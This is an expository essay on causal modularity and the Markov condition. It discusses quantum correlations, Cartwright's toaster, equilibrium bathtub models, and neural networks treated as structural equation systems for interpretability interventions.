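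Quantum mechanics provides harder cases for defenders of the condition because, on some interpretations, its chances do not reflect missing information. Suppose a source sends out two photons in an entangled state, which is a joint state that cannot be separated into one state for each photon. Each photon meets a polarising filter, and a lamp lights if the photon gets through. When the filters have the same setting and the entangled state is suitable, either both lamps light or neither does. Each lamp lights half the time, so the Markov condition would require both to light 25% of the time, but they do so 50% of the time.

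Describing the source in more detail does not easily restore screening off. Bell's theorem rules out ordinary hidden common causes whose influence travels no faster than light. Bohmian mechanics restores screening off by adding hidden facts about the particles, but Gebharter and Retzlaff note that only a minority of physicists accept it.

Hausman and Woodward gave two answers in 1999, either of which would remove the counterexample. The first was that the two measurement results are a single event, because nobody can intervene on one without acting on the other, so a model should represent them by one variable. The second was that they are distinct events with a non-causal relation between them.

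Paul Näger has argued against both. He assumes an objective collapse theory, in which a measurement randomly changes the entangled state into a separate state for each particle. "Measurement result" could then mean three things: the reading on a detector, the state of a particle some time after the collapse, or its state immediately after. An experimenter can move the pointer on one detector without moving the other, and a magnet can reverse the spin of one electron after the collapse without affecting its partner. Only the states immediately after the collapse cannot be set separately, because one collapse produces both. Näger argues that even these should be two variables, since the theory gives each particle its own complete state.

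Näger also finds no non-causal link between the results in the physics. The particles are no longer entangled after the collapse, and the collapse ends their connection. He compares it to cutting a piece of twine. The lengths of the two pieces always add up to the original length, but nobody would say that the cut connects them. He also rejects Gebharter and Retzlaff's proposal that conservation laws can provide the link. Measuring some entangled states changes the expected value of the total spin, so no law conserves that quantity in measurements generally.

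If he is right, whether these cases refute the implication depends on which events a model includes. Modularity and the Markov condition both fail for the states immediately after the collapse, so those states are no counterexample to the implication. But the detector readings can be set separately, so variable-level modularity holds for them. The Markov condition still fails for the readings, even though the model already includes their only common cause, the entangled state. The chemical factory has the same structure, because someone can empty one of the tanks even if nobody can stop the reaction from making one substance while it makes the other.

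The case depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics and the Everettian many-worlds view, the underlying process is deterministic, so it contains no genuine interactive common causes. Näger also leaves open whether entangled systems are causal systems at all. Suárez and San Pedro (2008) explain in *Causal Markov, Robustness and the Quantum Correlations* that people who think causation requires something close to determinism will take the failure of the Markov condition as a failure of causality, while those who reject that view will regard it as what probabilistic causes should produce.

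### Steel's repair and its cost

Steel criticises the argument without relying on any exotic system. He finds that even if it succeeded, its conclusion would be substantially weaker than the Markov condition. Suárez and San Pedro reproduce the condition in Hausman and Woodward's wording. For any distinct variables X and Y in the model, if X does not cause Y, then

P(X | Y, parents of X) = P(X | parents of X).

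This compares X with one other variable at a time, but the full condition also covers groups of variables. Suppose a machine prints three digits, choosing 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability. No digit causes another, and knowing one digit does not help predict either of the others. But any two digits determine the third. A model with no arrows therefore satisfies the formula for every pair but violates the full Markov condition.

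The machine's random choice is a common cause of all three digits, so a better model would include it. But the modeller could not tell from the pairwise premises that it is missing. No two digits are correlated, so the premise against unexplained correlations is satisfied, and altering one printed digit by hand does not change the others. The theorem about error terms excludes cases like this by requiring mutual independence.

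Steel says the argument also fails to establish its weaker conclusion, partly because Hausman and Woodward's modularity concerns only interventions that break arrows. When a doctor bans bananas, Cheryl's potassium level no longer affects whether she eats one. When the shop runs out on a day she is low in potassium, her potassium level still affects what she wants to eat, and the empty shelf adds another influence. In Woodward's terms, the shelf violates M1 because it does not fix the value of X by itself. Modularity therefore doesn't apply to the empty shelf without a further premise connecting it to interventions that break arrows.

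Steel holds that a reformulated version of modularity would make the argument valid. It would have to apply to groups of variables and to changes that leave the arrows in place. One example is the claim that the error term of X makes no difference to the joint distribution of all the variables X does not affect. The Markov condition then follows immediately, because that claim is the second step in the proof of the theorem.

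But the new premise is very close to the independence of the error terms. The two are equivalent in equations where the error term is added on, as in Y = 2X + U. If the variables are listed with causes before effects, the new premise implies that each variable's error term is independent of all the variables earlier in the list. The earlier error terms can be calculated from those variables by subtraction, so each error term is also independent of the earlier error terms. This holds for every variable in the list, so the error terms are mutually independent.

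The repaired argument is therefore hard to distinguish from the theorem Pearl and Verma had already proved. Steel doubts that it offers any substantially new insight into why the Markov condition holds. An interventionist might answer that the new premise at least clarifies what independent error terms mean in practice, by comparing them to separate controls for each variable, but this gives no reason to believe that the error terms are independent.

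### When one condition holds without the other

For an acyclic system, mutually independent error terms imply the Markov condition, whether or not the equations would still hold under an intervention. Equation-level modularity does not imply it, as Cheryl's case without potassium shows. Requiring the model to include every common cause rules out that example, but not the chemical factory or the detector readings. Adding the premise that common causes always screen off their effects from one another would rule out both, but it would assume the disputed part of the Markov condition.

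The truncated factorisation, which predicts the results of interventions, needs both modularity and the Markov condition. Modularity justifies keeping every factor but one, and the Markov condition justifies multiplying the factors that remain. If a manager ran the factory's process every day and multiplied the two success rates, she would expect both substances on 64% of days. Both would actually appear on 80% of days, even if running the process every day did not alter how it works.

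The Markov condition can also hold where modularity fails. In the job-training example, motivation (L) affects enrolment (A), and both affect employment (Y), so there is an arrow between every pair of variables. The Markov condition then requires only that the joint distribution equal P(L) × P(A | L) × P(Y | L, A). This is true of any joint distribution of three variables, so the figures for the 1,000 people satisfy the condition automatically. But if enrolling everyone crowded the classes, the equation for employment would change, and modularity would fail.

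A graph with its arrows pointing the wrong way can satisfy the condition too. Suppose someone thinks that Cheryl's migraines cause her potassium deficiency, which makes her eat bananas. Potassium screens off bananas from migraines in this graph just as it does in the correct one, so the data in her diary can't be used to distinguish the two. But the wrong graph gives a false prediction about a drug that prevents all her migraines. It predicts that she would be deficient on about 3% of days, the rate for days without a migraine in the original data, when in fact she would still be deficient on 20%. *From Dependence to Causation* therefore requires a true causal graph to satisfy the Markov condition and also to predict correctly the result of every intervention that is possible in the real system.

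## Can there be causation without modularity?

The chemical factory counts against the link between modularity and the Markov condition, but not against modularity itself, because a worker can fill or drain either tank separately. In a 2001 paper, Cartwright attacks modularity directly. Her main target is the idea that each effect in a causal system has a cause of its own, which would guarantee that each effect can be set independently. She thinks this is true of some systems but not others, such as an ordinary toaster.

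### Systems that are easy to learn about

Cartwright calls a system "epistemically convenient" when it has certain features that make it easy to investigate. Her definition covers deterministic systems with linear equations, such as these:

- X₁ = U₁
- X₂ = 2X₁ + U₂
- X₃ = X₁ + 3X₂ + U₃

Each variable has a U that affects it directly and affects other variables only through it. The Us are statistically independent, they can take any combination of values, and none is always zero.

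Suppose an investigator doesn't know that the coefficient in the last equation is 3. She can find it by raising U₂ by 1 while U₁ and U₃ stay the same. X₂ then rises by 1 and X₃ by 3. Philosophers call this the method of concomitant variation. Cartwright proves that in a convenient system, given some general assumptions about causal laws, a true equation is causally correct if and only if it correctly predicts the results of all such changes.

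Without U₂, X₂ would change only when X₁ did. Each unit of X₁ would still add 7 to X₃, but the investigator could no longer tell how much of the 7 came through X₂. So it would be useful if every causal system were convenient, but Cartwright doubts that they all are.

### The toaster and the bomb

Her toaster works as follows:

1. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate.
2. The contact completes a circuit, which switches on an electromagnet.
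3. The electromagnet attracts a catch, which releases a lever.
4. The lever moves forward, which pushes the toast rack open and also breaks the circuit.

A bolt joins a toaster's rack to its lever. As long as the toaster is intact, the rack moves exactly as the lever does, so the rack's equation is Rack = Lever, with no U. Nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone or holds it still while the lever moves. Yet the lever plainly moves the rack. If that is right, an effect can have a cause even when there is no separate cause that affects it alone.

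Cartwright also thinks that requiring every cause to be separately changeable makes causation depend on the wrong things. Whether the lever moves the rack should depend only on how the two are related. Under this requirement, it also depends on how the lever comes to move, because a lever that nothing could move in the right way would not count as a cause of anything.

Cartwright's other example is a bomb that nobody can defuse. A similar one is a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a cover that no one can penetrate without affecting every step at once. If all causal systems were convenient, either such devices would be impossible or the steps inside them would not be causal. Cartwright finds both options odd. Such a device does not seem impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, and its hidden steps might pass other tests for causation, for instance if each transfers energy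 to the next.

### Is the bolt a cause?

According to Cartwright, Hausman replies that what people call "the cause" is rarely the complete cause, which also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances. The lever is a cause of both the rack's movement and the break in the circuit, but the bolt contributes only to the rack's movement. Since the rack and the circuit are in different places, something could also disturb one without disturbing the other.

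Cartwright accepts that many disturbances act on only one effect. But to make a system convenient, a disturbance has to add to or subtract from the other causes' contributions, so that the effect can take any of its values. Disturbances often destroy the causal relation instead. For example, a hammer blow that snaps the bolt ends the lever's influence on the rack without giving the rack any extra push.

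One of her several answers about the bolt is that it is part of the toaster's design rather than one of the causes operating within it. No law connects levers in general with racks in general, so the question of whether the lever moves the rack makes sense only for a particular design, and this design includes the bolt.

If the bolt counts as a cause anyway, it needs a probability distribution, and Cartwright asks where that would come from. Among toasters that match the design, every bolt is in place, so the bolt never varies and can't be tested. Among toasters from a real factory, some bolts are missing, but the same careless worker may also have misplaced the trip plate, so the faults may be correlated. An imaginary collection of toasters doesn't help either, because to say what their racks would do, someone would already have to know how the toaster works, and that knowledge would probably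 settle the causal question without a test. She also doubts that factors like the bolt vary enough to produce an effect's full range of values.

Her point about design is the least convincing. Someone repairing a toaster whose rack stays shut will say that the missing bolt caused the fault, and whether the bolt is a variable or a background condition seems to depend on the question, as it did with the oxygen for the grill. But her points about correlation and range still hold, because Hausman's reply shows only that someone could separate the rack from the lever, not that the rack has an independent cause that can move it anywhere.

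### A test or a truth condition?

One possible explanation for why people expect all causal systems to be convenient, which the philosopher Arthur Fine suggested to Cartwright, is a kind of operationalism, the view that a claim means no more than the procedure for testing it. Convenient systems allow a very simple test of causal claims. On this explanation, defenders of modularity treat the conditions for a good test as conditions for the claim to be true.

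Cartwright argues that even an operationalist has no reason to do this, because investigators can use concomitant variation in other systems too. Suppose that raising U by 1 raises X by 2 and Y by 10. If U affects Y only through X, each unit of X adds 5 to Y. If U also adds 4 to Y by another route, only 6 of the 10 comes through X, and each unit of X adds 3. In both cases the investigator has to know how much U adds to Y by other routes, and zero isn't always the easiest amount to establish.

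In drug trials, for example, researchers don't normally search for a way of giving the drug that has no placebo effect. They give the control group a dummy pill so that the placebo effects in the two groups cancel. Cartwright concedes that convenience makes randomised trials easier, since randomisation balances the background causes but does nothing about a second route from the treatment to the outcome.

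She treats an argument from Hausman's 1998 book in the same way. Hausman says that people need the concept of causation because they act on the world as well as observe it, and they cannot predict the results of their interventions from laws alone. Cartwright replies that someone who knows the size of every route from U to Y can predict the result of changing U. That person may need some method of changing X, but the method can also affect Y by routes that bypass X.

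Pearl defended modularity on different grounds at a seminar in 2000, arguing that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without it. Suppose V completely determines both X and Y, and neither affects the other. The claim that Y would have been different if X had been is true if the change in X came from a change in V, but false if something replaced the equation for X and left V alone. Pearl's rule always selects the second reading, which gives the right answer about causes. Cartwright points out that a rule that always selected the first reading would remove the ambiguity just as well, and would suit some purposes. Pearl could insist that only his rule connects counterfactuals with causes in the right way. But she says this would show only that an excellent method for judging causal claims does not work in every system, not that systems where it fails contain no causes.

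Woodward answers the operationalism charge in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability. He says interventionists accept that purely observational data can support a causal claim, which they interpret as a claim about what would happen under an intervention. On this view, the claim can make sense and be true even if nobody could ever carry out the intervention.

Cartwright also objects that interventionism relies on a single criterion. She thinks that contact, the transfer of energy and usefulness for control can each matter more in some cases than in others. Woodward accepts that his account uses a single criterion, but he asks for a realistic case in which another criterion conflicts with his and clearly gives the better answer. He does not think Cartwright has supplied an uncontroversial one.

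Asgari-Targhi, Asgari-Targhi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Scientific Inquiry*, side with Cartwright in rejecting the rule that only separately manipulable variables can be causes. They distinguish causation as a physical process from causation as making a difference, and argue that scientists often mean the former. Astronomers, for example, study the sun's outer atmosphere with mathematical models because they can't experiment on it. But that limit is practical, and Woodward already allows for it. And as Asgari-Targhi and colleagues point out, their simplest model of a causal process, a pair of equations for foxes and squirrels, also supports claims about what would happen if someone intervened on one of the populations.

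### Setting a variable and being able to change it

Woodward's reply depends on what it means for an intervention to be possible, and the encyclopedia entry distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A setting intervention just gives a variable a new value in the model. A possibility-constrained intervention must also be coherently possible, in a sense broad enough to include moving the Moon.

The setting notion and the constrained notion can differ on what causes what. Let X record whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, and Y whether it is warm-blooded. Changing X in the equation changes Y, so on the setting notion, being a kitten causes warm-bloodedness. On the constrained notion it does not, because no one has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a particular lizard into a kitten. Pearl's mathematics uses the setting notion, but he seems to want something stronger when he writes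 that causation disappears from a model of the whole universe because nothing is left outside to intervene.

The toaster easily satisfies modularity on the setting notion. The modeller keeps Lever = 1, replaces Rack = Lever with Rack = 0, and predicts that the rack stays shut while the circuit still breaks. But one can perform the same operation on any list of structural equations, so we learn nothing about toasters from it.

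The constrained notion requires a coherent account of how the rack could stay still while the lever moves. Mechanics provides one. If someone took out the bolt, the rack would stay still, the lever would still move, and the circuit would still break. Gripping the rack with the bolt in place would not work, because that would also stop the lever. Taking out the bolt abolishes the relation through which the lever moves the rack, but any hard intervention on the rack has to do that. So the toaster has equation-level modularity but lacks independent settability under its existing laws.

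Cartwright can accept this result, because her 2001 argument is about whether effects can vary under the existing laws. She also discusses replacing one law while keeping the rest, but says only that she sees no reason why the right alternative arrangement must always be possible, and the toaster is not a case where it is impossible.

The bomb is a harder case because no one can get at its parts. Still, physics determines that if the timer ran and the detonator failed to fire, the bomb would not explode. The constrained notion therefore allows causation inside the sealed cover, which removes Cartwright's choice between calling such bombs impossible and calling them non-causal. But modularity now offers much less than it seemed to, because it no longer gives anyone a means of control or even a test. The evidence that the detonator matters has to come from theory or from similar bombs without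 the cover. Cartwright's remark about imaginary toasters applies here too, since anyone who has that evidence probably knows the causal facts already.

### Can a new division always save modularity?

A defender can also say that the toaster was badly divided into parts. The defender could treat the lever and the rack as a single part, so that nothing in the model needs to move separately. But then the model no longer represents the lever as moving the rack, which was the fact in dispute. The defender could instead add the bolt as a variable, with 1 for in place and 0 for missing, and write Rack = Lever × Bolt. This keeps the causal claim and also predicts what happens when the bolt falls out.

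Woodward treats inseparable parts as a sign that the system has been divided wrongly, which encourages such repairs. If a repair is always available, no experiment could refute the general thesis that every causal system has *some* division into parts that can change separately. In this form, the thesis is more like advice to modellers than a discovery about the world.

A claim about one particular model is different. *Intervening and Letting Go* (Weinberger 2021) examines what Denver Dash and Marek Druzdzel call the manipulation postulate, which says that intervening on a variable changes the causal graph at most by removing arrows that point into that variable. To show that a model violates this, a critic has to establish that some action counts as an intervention, work out the system's causal graph after the action, and find an arrow that the original graph lacked. Weinberger expects defenders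 to reply that the action was not a real intervention. That reply can be wrong, because whether the action affected anything except through the variable it targeted is a fact about the world.

So modularity is testable once someone has named the variables. If the test fails and someone then changes the variables, whether the change is justified depends on what else it correctly predicts. Adding a variable for the bolt, for example, correctly predicts how a broken toaster behaves. A change that only removed the failure of modularity would deserve more suspicion.

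### A bathtub at equilibrium

Systems that settle into a steady state give the clearest examples of named variables that fail. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon introduced the standard one in 1994. Water runs into a bathtub from a tap and out through an open drain. With invented units that keep the numbers small, three equations hold once the water level has settled:

- Outflow = Inflow
- Outflow = Drain size × √Pressure
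- Pressure = 4 × Depth

Let the inflow be 12 litres a minute and the drain size 2. The outflow is then 12, the pressure at the drain is 36, and the water is 9 centimetres deep.

To turn these into structural equations, a modeller has to decide which variable each one determines. The first contains only one unknown, the outflow, so it must determine that. The second then has to determine the pressure, and the third the depth. The arrows therefore run from inflow to outflow to pressure to depth. In larger systems several pairings may be possible, but *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) explains that they all lead to the same causal ordering, whichever one the modeller chooses.

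Now someone saws off the top of the tub at 4 centimetres, and the surplus water spills over the edge. The modeller represents this by deleting the equation for depth, Pressure = 4 × Depth, and the model predicts that the outflow will stay at 12 and the pressure at 36. In fact the pressure falls to 16, and only 8 of the 12 litres a minute leave through the drain. The deleted equation still holds, but Outflow = Inflow, which the modeller kept, fails.

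Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, works through every way of fixing one variable in this system by replacing one equation. Three of them fix the depth:

| How someone fixes the depth at 4 | Equation that stops holding | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does (the depth is 9) | None | 12 | 36 |
| Saw off the top and let the surplus spill | Outflow = Inflow | 8 | 16 |
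| Plug the drain, pipe the inflow straight to the outlet and keep the tub full to a cut edge | Outflow = Drain size × √Pressure | 12 | 16 |
| Seal the tub with a lid at that height, completely full | Pressure = 4 × Depth | 12 | 36 |

Mooij concludes that do(Depth = 4) is ambiguous, and that a modeller has to say which equation the intervention replaces. Some combinations of intervention and equation are impossible. If 12 litres a minute keep coming in and the level has to stay steady, altering only the drain can't hold the outflow at 8 litres a minute.

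Under each of the three interventions, one equation fails and the other two still hold. The mechanisms are therefore autonomous, and Mooij calls them "independent/modular/autonomous mechanisms" in a talk, *Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026). But the system violates Pearl's further assumption that each variable has one mechanism of its own, which an intervention on that variable disables.

Woodward's conditions remove some of the ambiguity, but not in a way that helps the equilibrium model. The lid and the pipe both break condition M2, because the lid affects the pressure by pressing on the water and the pipe affects the outflow, each by a route that bypasses depth. Sawing off the top, the intervention whose result the model gets wrong, seems to satisfy all four conditions, because it changes the flow through the drain only by lowering the water.

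### Repairing the model or limiting its use

Adding time to the model fixes this. In the dynamic version, the difference between inflow and outflow determines how fast the depth changes, the depth determines the pressure, and the pressure and the drain size determine the outflow. If someone holds the depth at 4, this model correctly gives a pressure of 16 and an outflow of 8. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) describes the general problem, which is that holding a variable fixed and then letting the system settle can give a different model from letting the system settle first and then deleting that variable's equation. Modellers who start from equilibrium data use the second order.

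Dash also simulated the bathtub, with random errors and with pressure and outflow that took time to respond. He ran a causal discovery algorithm on 10,000 simulated records at each of 29 time scales. As the measurements came later, the algorithm recovered four different graphs in the order he had predicted. Depth affects pressure in two of the earlier graphs, but pressure affects depth in the last one, after everything has settled. The last graph fits the statistical independences in the equilibrium data, as the Markov condition requires, but anyone who relied on it to fix the depth would be misled.

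Dash infers that equilibrium models are unsafe for causal reasoning unless they pass his test. Weinberger disagrees and gives the example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. In units where pressure × volume = temperature, suppose a weight on the piston keeps the pressure at 6. At a temperature of 60 the volume is 10, and heating the gas to 90 raises the volume to 15. If someone instead pins the piston at a volume of 10 and then heats the gas to 90, the pressure rises to 9. A model of the free piston, in which only the weight determines the pressure, wrongly predicts 6.

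But the model of the pinned piston has a matching fault, since it can't predict what happens when someone pulls out the pin, an action Weinberger calls "letting go". Equilibrium models have a symbol for holding a variable fixed but none for releasing it, so only the free-piston model makes a false prediction. Weinberger sees no reason to count this against the model, which correctly describes how volume responds to the weight and the temperature as long as nobody holds the piston.

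The free-piston model is a fairly strong case for causation without full modularity, and it doesn't depend on sealed bombs. It describes real effects of real interventions and fails only for interventions on the volume. The practical drawback is that, as Weinberger admits, the model doesn't indicate this exception, so a user has to learn it from the dynamics.

Adding variables is not always an option for someone who wants a model of the equilibrium alone. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove that for one common chemical reaction no set of structural equations in the equilibrium amounts will do. An enzyme (E) binds a substance (S) to form a complex (C), which then releases a product and the enzyme. If every rate constant is 1, their method gives these equations for the first three amounts:

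- S = (1 + C) / E
- E = 2C / S
- C = S × E / 2

Experiments that fix all the amounts but one determine exactly these equations. Both S = 2, E = 1, C = 1 and S = 1, E = 2, C = 1 satisfy them. The real reaction settles on the first solution if the initial amounts of free and bound enzyme add up to 2, and on the second if they add up to 3, but the equations don't include that total.

Blom and colleagues propose a more general kind of model, which specifies the interventions under which each equation holds. For example, the total amount of enzyme stays constant unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the complex. This partly restores Haavelmo's original idea that an equation's autonomy depends on which changes it holds under. Different equations in one model can hold under different changes.

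### Systems that adapt

Many systems respond to an intervention by undoing part of its effect. Suppose someone widens the bathtub's drain from 2 to 3. The outflow jumps from 12 to 18, then falls with the water level until the depth reaches 4 and the outflow is back at 12. The wider drain has a temporary effect on the outflow and a permanent effect on the depth. Weinberger gives the example of a room with a thermostat, where turning on an oven may raise the temperature five minutes later but not an hour later.

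An experimenter who measured only the final outflow would conclude that the drain has no effect on it. This is true of the lasting effect but not of the first few minutes. The two claims are compatible because outflow now and outflow in an hour are different variables. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) adds that an intervention can act on a variable's rate of change without fixing its value. In the original tub, adding a bucket of water raises the depth only briefly, while a second tap running at 4 litres a minute raises it from 9 centimetres to 16 for as long as the tap is on.

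Other recent work examines when a model without time can replace one with it. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, shows how to turn a common type of time-series model into structural equations that describe the equilibrium and still predict the effects of interventions, provided the system is stable. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) surveys similar efforts, including Ryan and Dablander's models of the long-term effects of interventions. Stability matters because some systems never settle once a variable is fixed. In the enzyme reaction, holding the complex at any level other than 1 makes the difference between S and E increase or decrease indefinitely, so the system has no new equilibrium.

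A system can also adapt through a backup. The encyclopedia entry describes a group of genes, G₁, that produces a trait, and a second group, G₂, that stays inactive unless G₁ fails. Disabling G₁ switches on G₂, and the trait appears anyway. No equation has broken down, since G₂'s equation already includes this response. But a geneticist who didn't know about G₂ would conclude that G₁ has nothing to do with the trait. The geneticist can avoid this mistake by keeping G₂ disabled while varying G₁.

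## A neural network as a system of structural equations

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. Its equations are already written, unlike those for a toaster or a bathtub, so nobody has to guess which variable each one determines.

A typical step multiplies several earlier numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The number that comes out is an activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the network. A common choice for the simple function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A very small network might consist of these equations:

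- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, which are never negative, h₁ and h₂ are hidden activations, and y is the output. For the input (1, 0), both hidden activations are 1 and y is 2. For (3, 1), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2, and y is 6.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes how to read a network like this as a causal model. The inputs get their values from outside, and every activation and output has a structural equation. The graph has an arrow wherever the program uses one number to compute another, so the computation graph is also the causal graph. In the small network, arrows run from x₁ and x₂ to both hidden activations, and from both hidden activations to y.

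### Overwriting an activation

An experimenter can stop the program partway through, replace an activation with another number and let the program continue. In an ablation, for example, setting h₁ to 0 for the input (1, 0) reduces y from 2 to 1. In activation patching, the new number comes from a run on a different input. The input (3, 1) makes h₁ equal 4, and patching that value into the run on (1, 0) changes y to 5. The ablation and the patch are both hard interventions on h₁.

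*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes equation-level modularity in its definition of these interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, likewise fix chosen activations "while the rest of the network operates as usual".

As with the toaster, such a definition proves nothing by itself. In the network, though, the computer actually carries out the replacement. Whatever number the experimenter writes into h₁, the program still computes h₂ from x₁ and x₂ by the same instructions and still adds h₁ and h₂ to get y. A programming error could prevent this, for example by storing h₁ and h₂ in the same place in memory, but the experimenter could find and correct it.

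The full computation graph also meets the other two requirements. h₁ does not cause h₂, and setting h₁ does not change h₂. An experimenter can also set the two hidden activations to any pair of numbers. Unlike with springs and gears, modularity does not have to be limited to some range of values, because the last step is still addition whether h₁ is a million or −5.

McGrath and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual situation in causal research. They know the causal model with complete certainty, can carry out long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once. But they don't understand the variables, because a large network has an enormous number of them and most have no obvious meaning. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare this to having unlimited access to every neuron in a brain. Many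 philosophers and psychologists have argued that such access would still leave us far from understanding thought.

Even in a modular system, a component's contribution to the output can change when another component changes. Many language models divide a list of activations by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size, before computing the output. Suppose the list is (3, 4). Its root mean square is about 3.5, so the first number becomes about 0.85. If an experimenter overwrites the 4 with 0, the root mean square falls to about 2.1 and the first number becomes about 1.41. The first activation is still 3 and the rule for dividing is the same, but the activation's contribution has grown by two thirds. McGrath and colleagues hold the divisor at its original value to measure a layer's direct contribution. A network can also contain backups, like the second group of genes, and experiments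 are needed to find out how often they matter in real circuits.

### Combinations that no input produces

Because the inputs are never negative, x₁ + x₂ is never less than x₁ − x₂, and h₁ is never less than h₂. Setting h₁ to 0 for the input (1, 0) leaves h₂ at 1, a combination that no input can produce. Patching in the value of h₁ from the input (0, 0) creates the same combination, because h₁ is naturally 0 only when h₂ is also 0.

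Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single activations between enough different inputs will eventually produce an unnatural combination, unless the natural combinations form a box with its sides parallel to the axes. In the small network the natural combinations form a wedge, so this exception does not apply.

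An unnatural combination does not violate modularity, since y = h₁ + h₂ correctly gives 1, but the experiment may reveal little about how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which the outputs of three ReLU units add up to a score. A positive score means that the input belongs to class A, and class B inputs score 0. The third unit is inactive for every natural input of either class. A researcher takes the average difference between the two classes' activations in the layer before these units and adds it to the activations for a class B input. In one of the two possible cases, the score rises to 0.5 entirely because the third unit becomes active. No natural input uses this route, but the researcher might conclude that the intervention reproduces the way the network recognises class A.

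Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They don't think every unnatural combination is a problem, because later layers may ignore the difference. Whether it matters also depends on what the researcher wants to show. A claim about what the network would compute if h₁ were 0 is true even if h₁ is never 0 in those circumstances, but a claim about which route the network normally uses needs more support.

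One way to avoid unnatural combinations is to change the input instead of the activation. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, looks for inputs that gradually lower a chosen group of activations, runs them through the unaltered network and records which other activations change. In the two-unit network, the only input that lowers h₁ to 0 is (0, 0), which also lowers h₂ and y to 0, whereas overwriting h₁ for the input (1, 0) left y at 1. Changing the input shows which activations rise and fall together, but it does not isolate the effect of h₁, because the input also affects y through h₂.

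Bleher describes the resulting links as causal, but an interventionist would not accept all of them. In a small network built by hand to classify points in a plane, some of the strongest links run in both directions between early units and the later units they feed. Overwriting a later unit cannot affect an earlier one, so the backward links are not causal in the interventionist's sense, just as the link from the barometer to the pressure is not.

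### A summary that leaves out an arrow

The full set of equations is too long to serve as an explanation of a large network. Researchers therefore look for a circuit, which Sun and Toneva (2026) describe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* as a minimal part of the computation graph that drives the behaviour being studied. Researchers then try to identify the algorithm that the circuit carries out. Modularity holds by construction for the full graph, but it is not guaranteed for this shorter description.

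Suppose that x₂ is 0 in all of a researcher's data. Then h₁ and h₂ are always equal, and the researcher can summarise the network as y = 2h₁. The summary fits the data perfectly but gives wrong predictions as soon as someone overwrites either hidden activation:

| Input | Change | y in the network | y according to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | None | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | None | 4 | 4 |
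| (1, 0) | h₁ set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | h₁ set to 3 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | h₂ set to 0 | 1 | 2 |

The summary leaves out the arrow from h₂ to y. In Haavelmo's terms, its equation is confluent because it combines y = h₁ + h₂ with h₁ = h₂. The equation is not autonomous, since h₁ = h₂ holds only while x₂ is 0 and nobody intervenes. Unlike Z = 7X + W, it fails even under interventions on the variable on its own right-hand side.

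The data could not have shown the researcher which equation to choose. When h₁ and h₂ are always equal, y = 3h₁ − h₂ fits as well as y = h₁ + h₂, and so does any other pair of coefficients that add up to 2. Frisch described the same problem using planes that meet in a line. More varied inputs would help, since for (3, 1) the summary gives 8 and the network gives 6. A single ablation would also expose the error.

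A summary can be correct about interventions without mentioning every unit. As long as x₂ is 0, the equation y = h₁ + x₁ gives the right output under any intervention on h₁, even though it omits h₂, because it keeps an arrow from x₁ to y that bypasses h₁. The summary must include every route by which the input affects the output, at least for the interventions it is supposed to cover.

The researcher could instead keep the formula and change the variable. If m is the average of h₁ and h₂, then y = 2m holds for every input and under every change to the hidden activations. The original summary was wrong only because it identified the variable with h₁ alone.

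This freedom to redefine variables is useful, but it can make a summary too easy to confirm. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow arbitrarily complicated translations between activations and variables. They also found translations that passed every interventional test on untrained language models with random weights. Requiring linear translations prevents this, but then the researcher is assuming that the network encodes information linearly.

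Some summaries of a network are right about every change within its normal range but wrong outside it. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which part of a network checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. One unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the inputs match, and exactly one is 1 if they don't. The summary has a variable that records a match whenever the two units are equal, but the next layer uses only their sum. If an experimenter sets both units to 1, the summary records a match even though the sum is 2, which the rest of the network treats as a mismatch. The kind of summary Geiger and colleagues have in mind avoids this conflict because it covers only changes to values that the network reaches on real inputs. It therefore needs Hausman and Woodward's restriction to some range, which the full network did not.

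A score for how well a summary predicts interventions therefore means little unless we know which interventions were tested. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state how they choose them. Swapping each variable's value between two inputs with a probability of 10% tests the summary under mild changes. Raising the probability to 50% makes the changes much more severe, and a summary that scored well at 10% may not score well at 50%.

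### Weights that appear in more than one equation

So far every change has been to an activation. A researcher can also change a weight, and here modularity can fail even if nothing has been left out. Consider a network with one weight, w, that appears in two equations:

- h₁ = w × x₁
- h₂ = w × x₂
- y = h₁ + h₂

Let w be 2 and the input be (1, 3), so that h₁ is 2, h₂ is 6 and y is 8. Overwriting h₁ with 3 leaves h₂ at 6 and raises y to 9. Changing w to 3 also raises h₁ to 3, but it raises h₂ to 9 and y to 12.

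Editing w therefore replaces two factors in the joint distribution, so it does not fit Lange and Kording's formula for modularity, in which only one factor changes.

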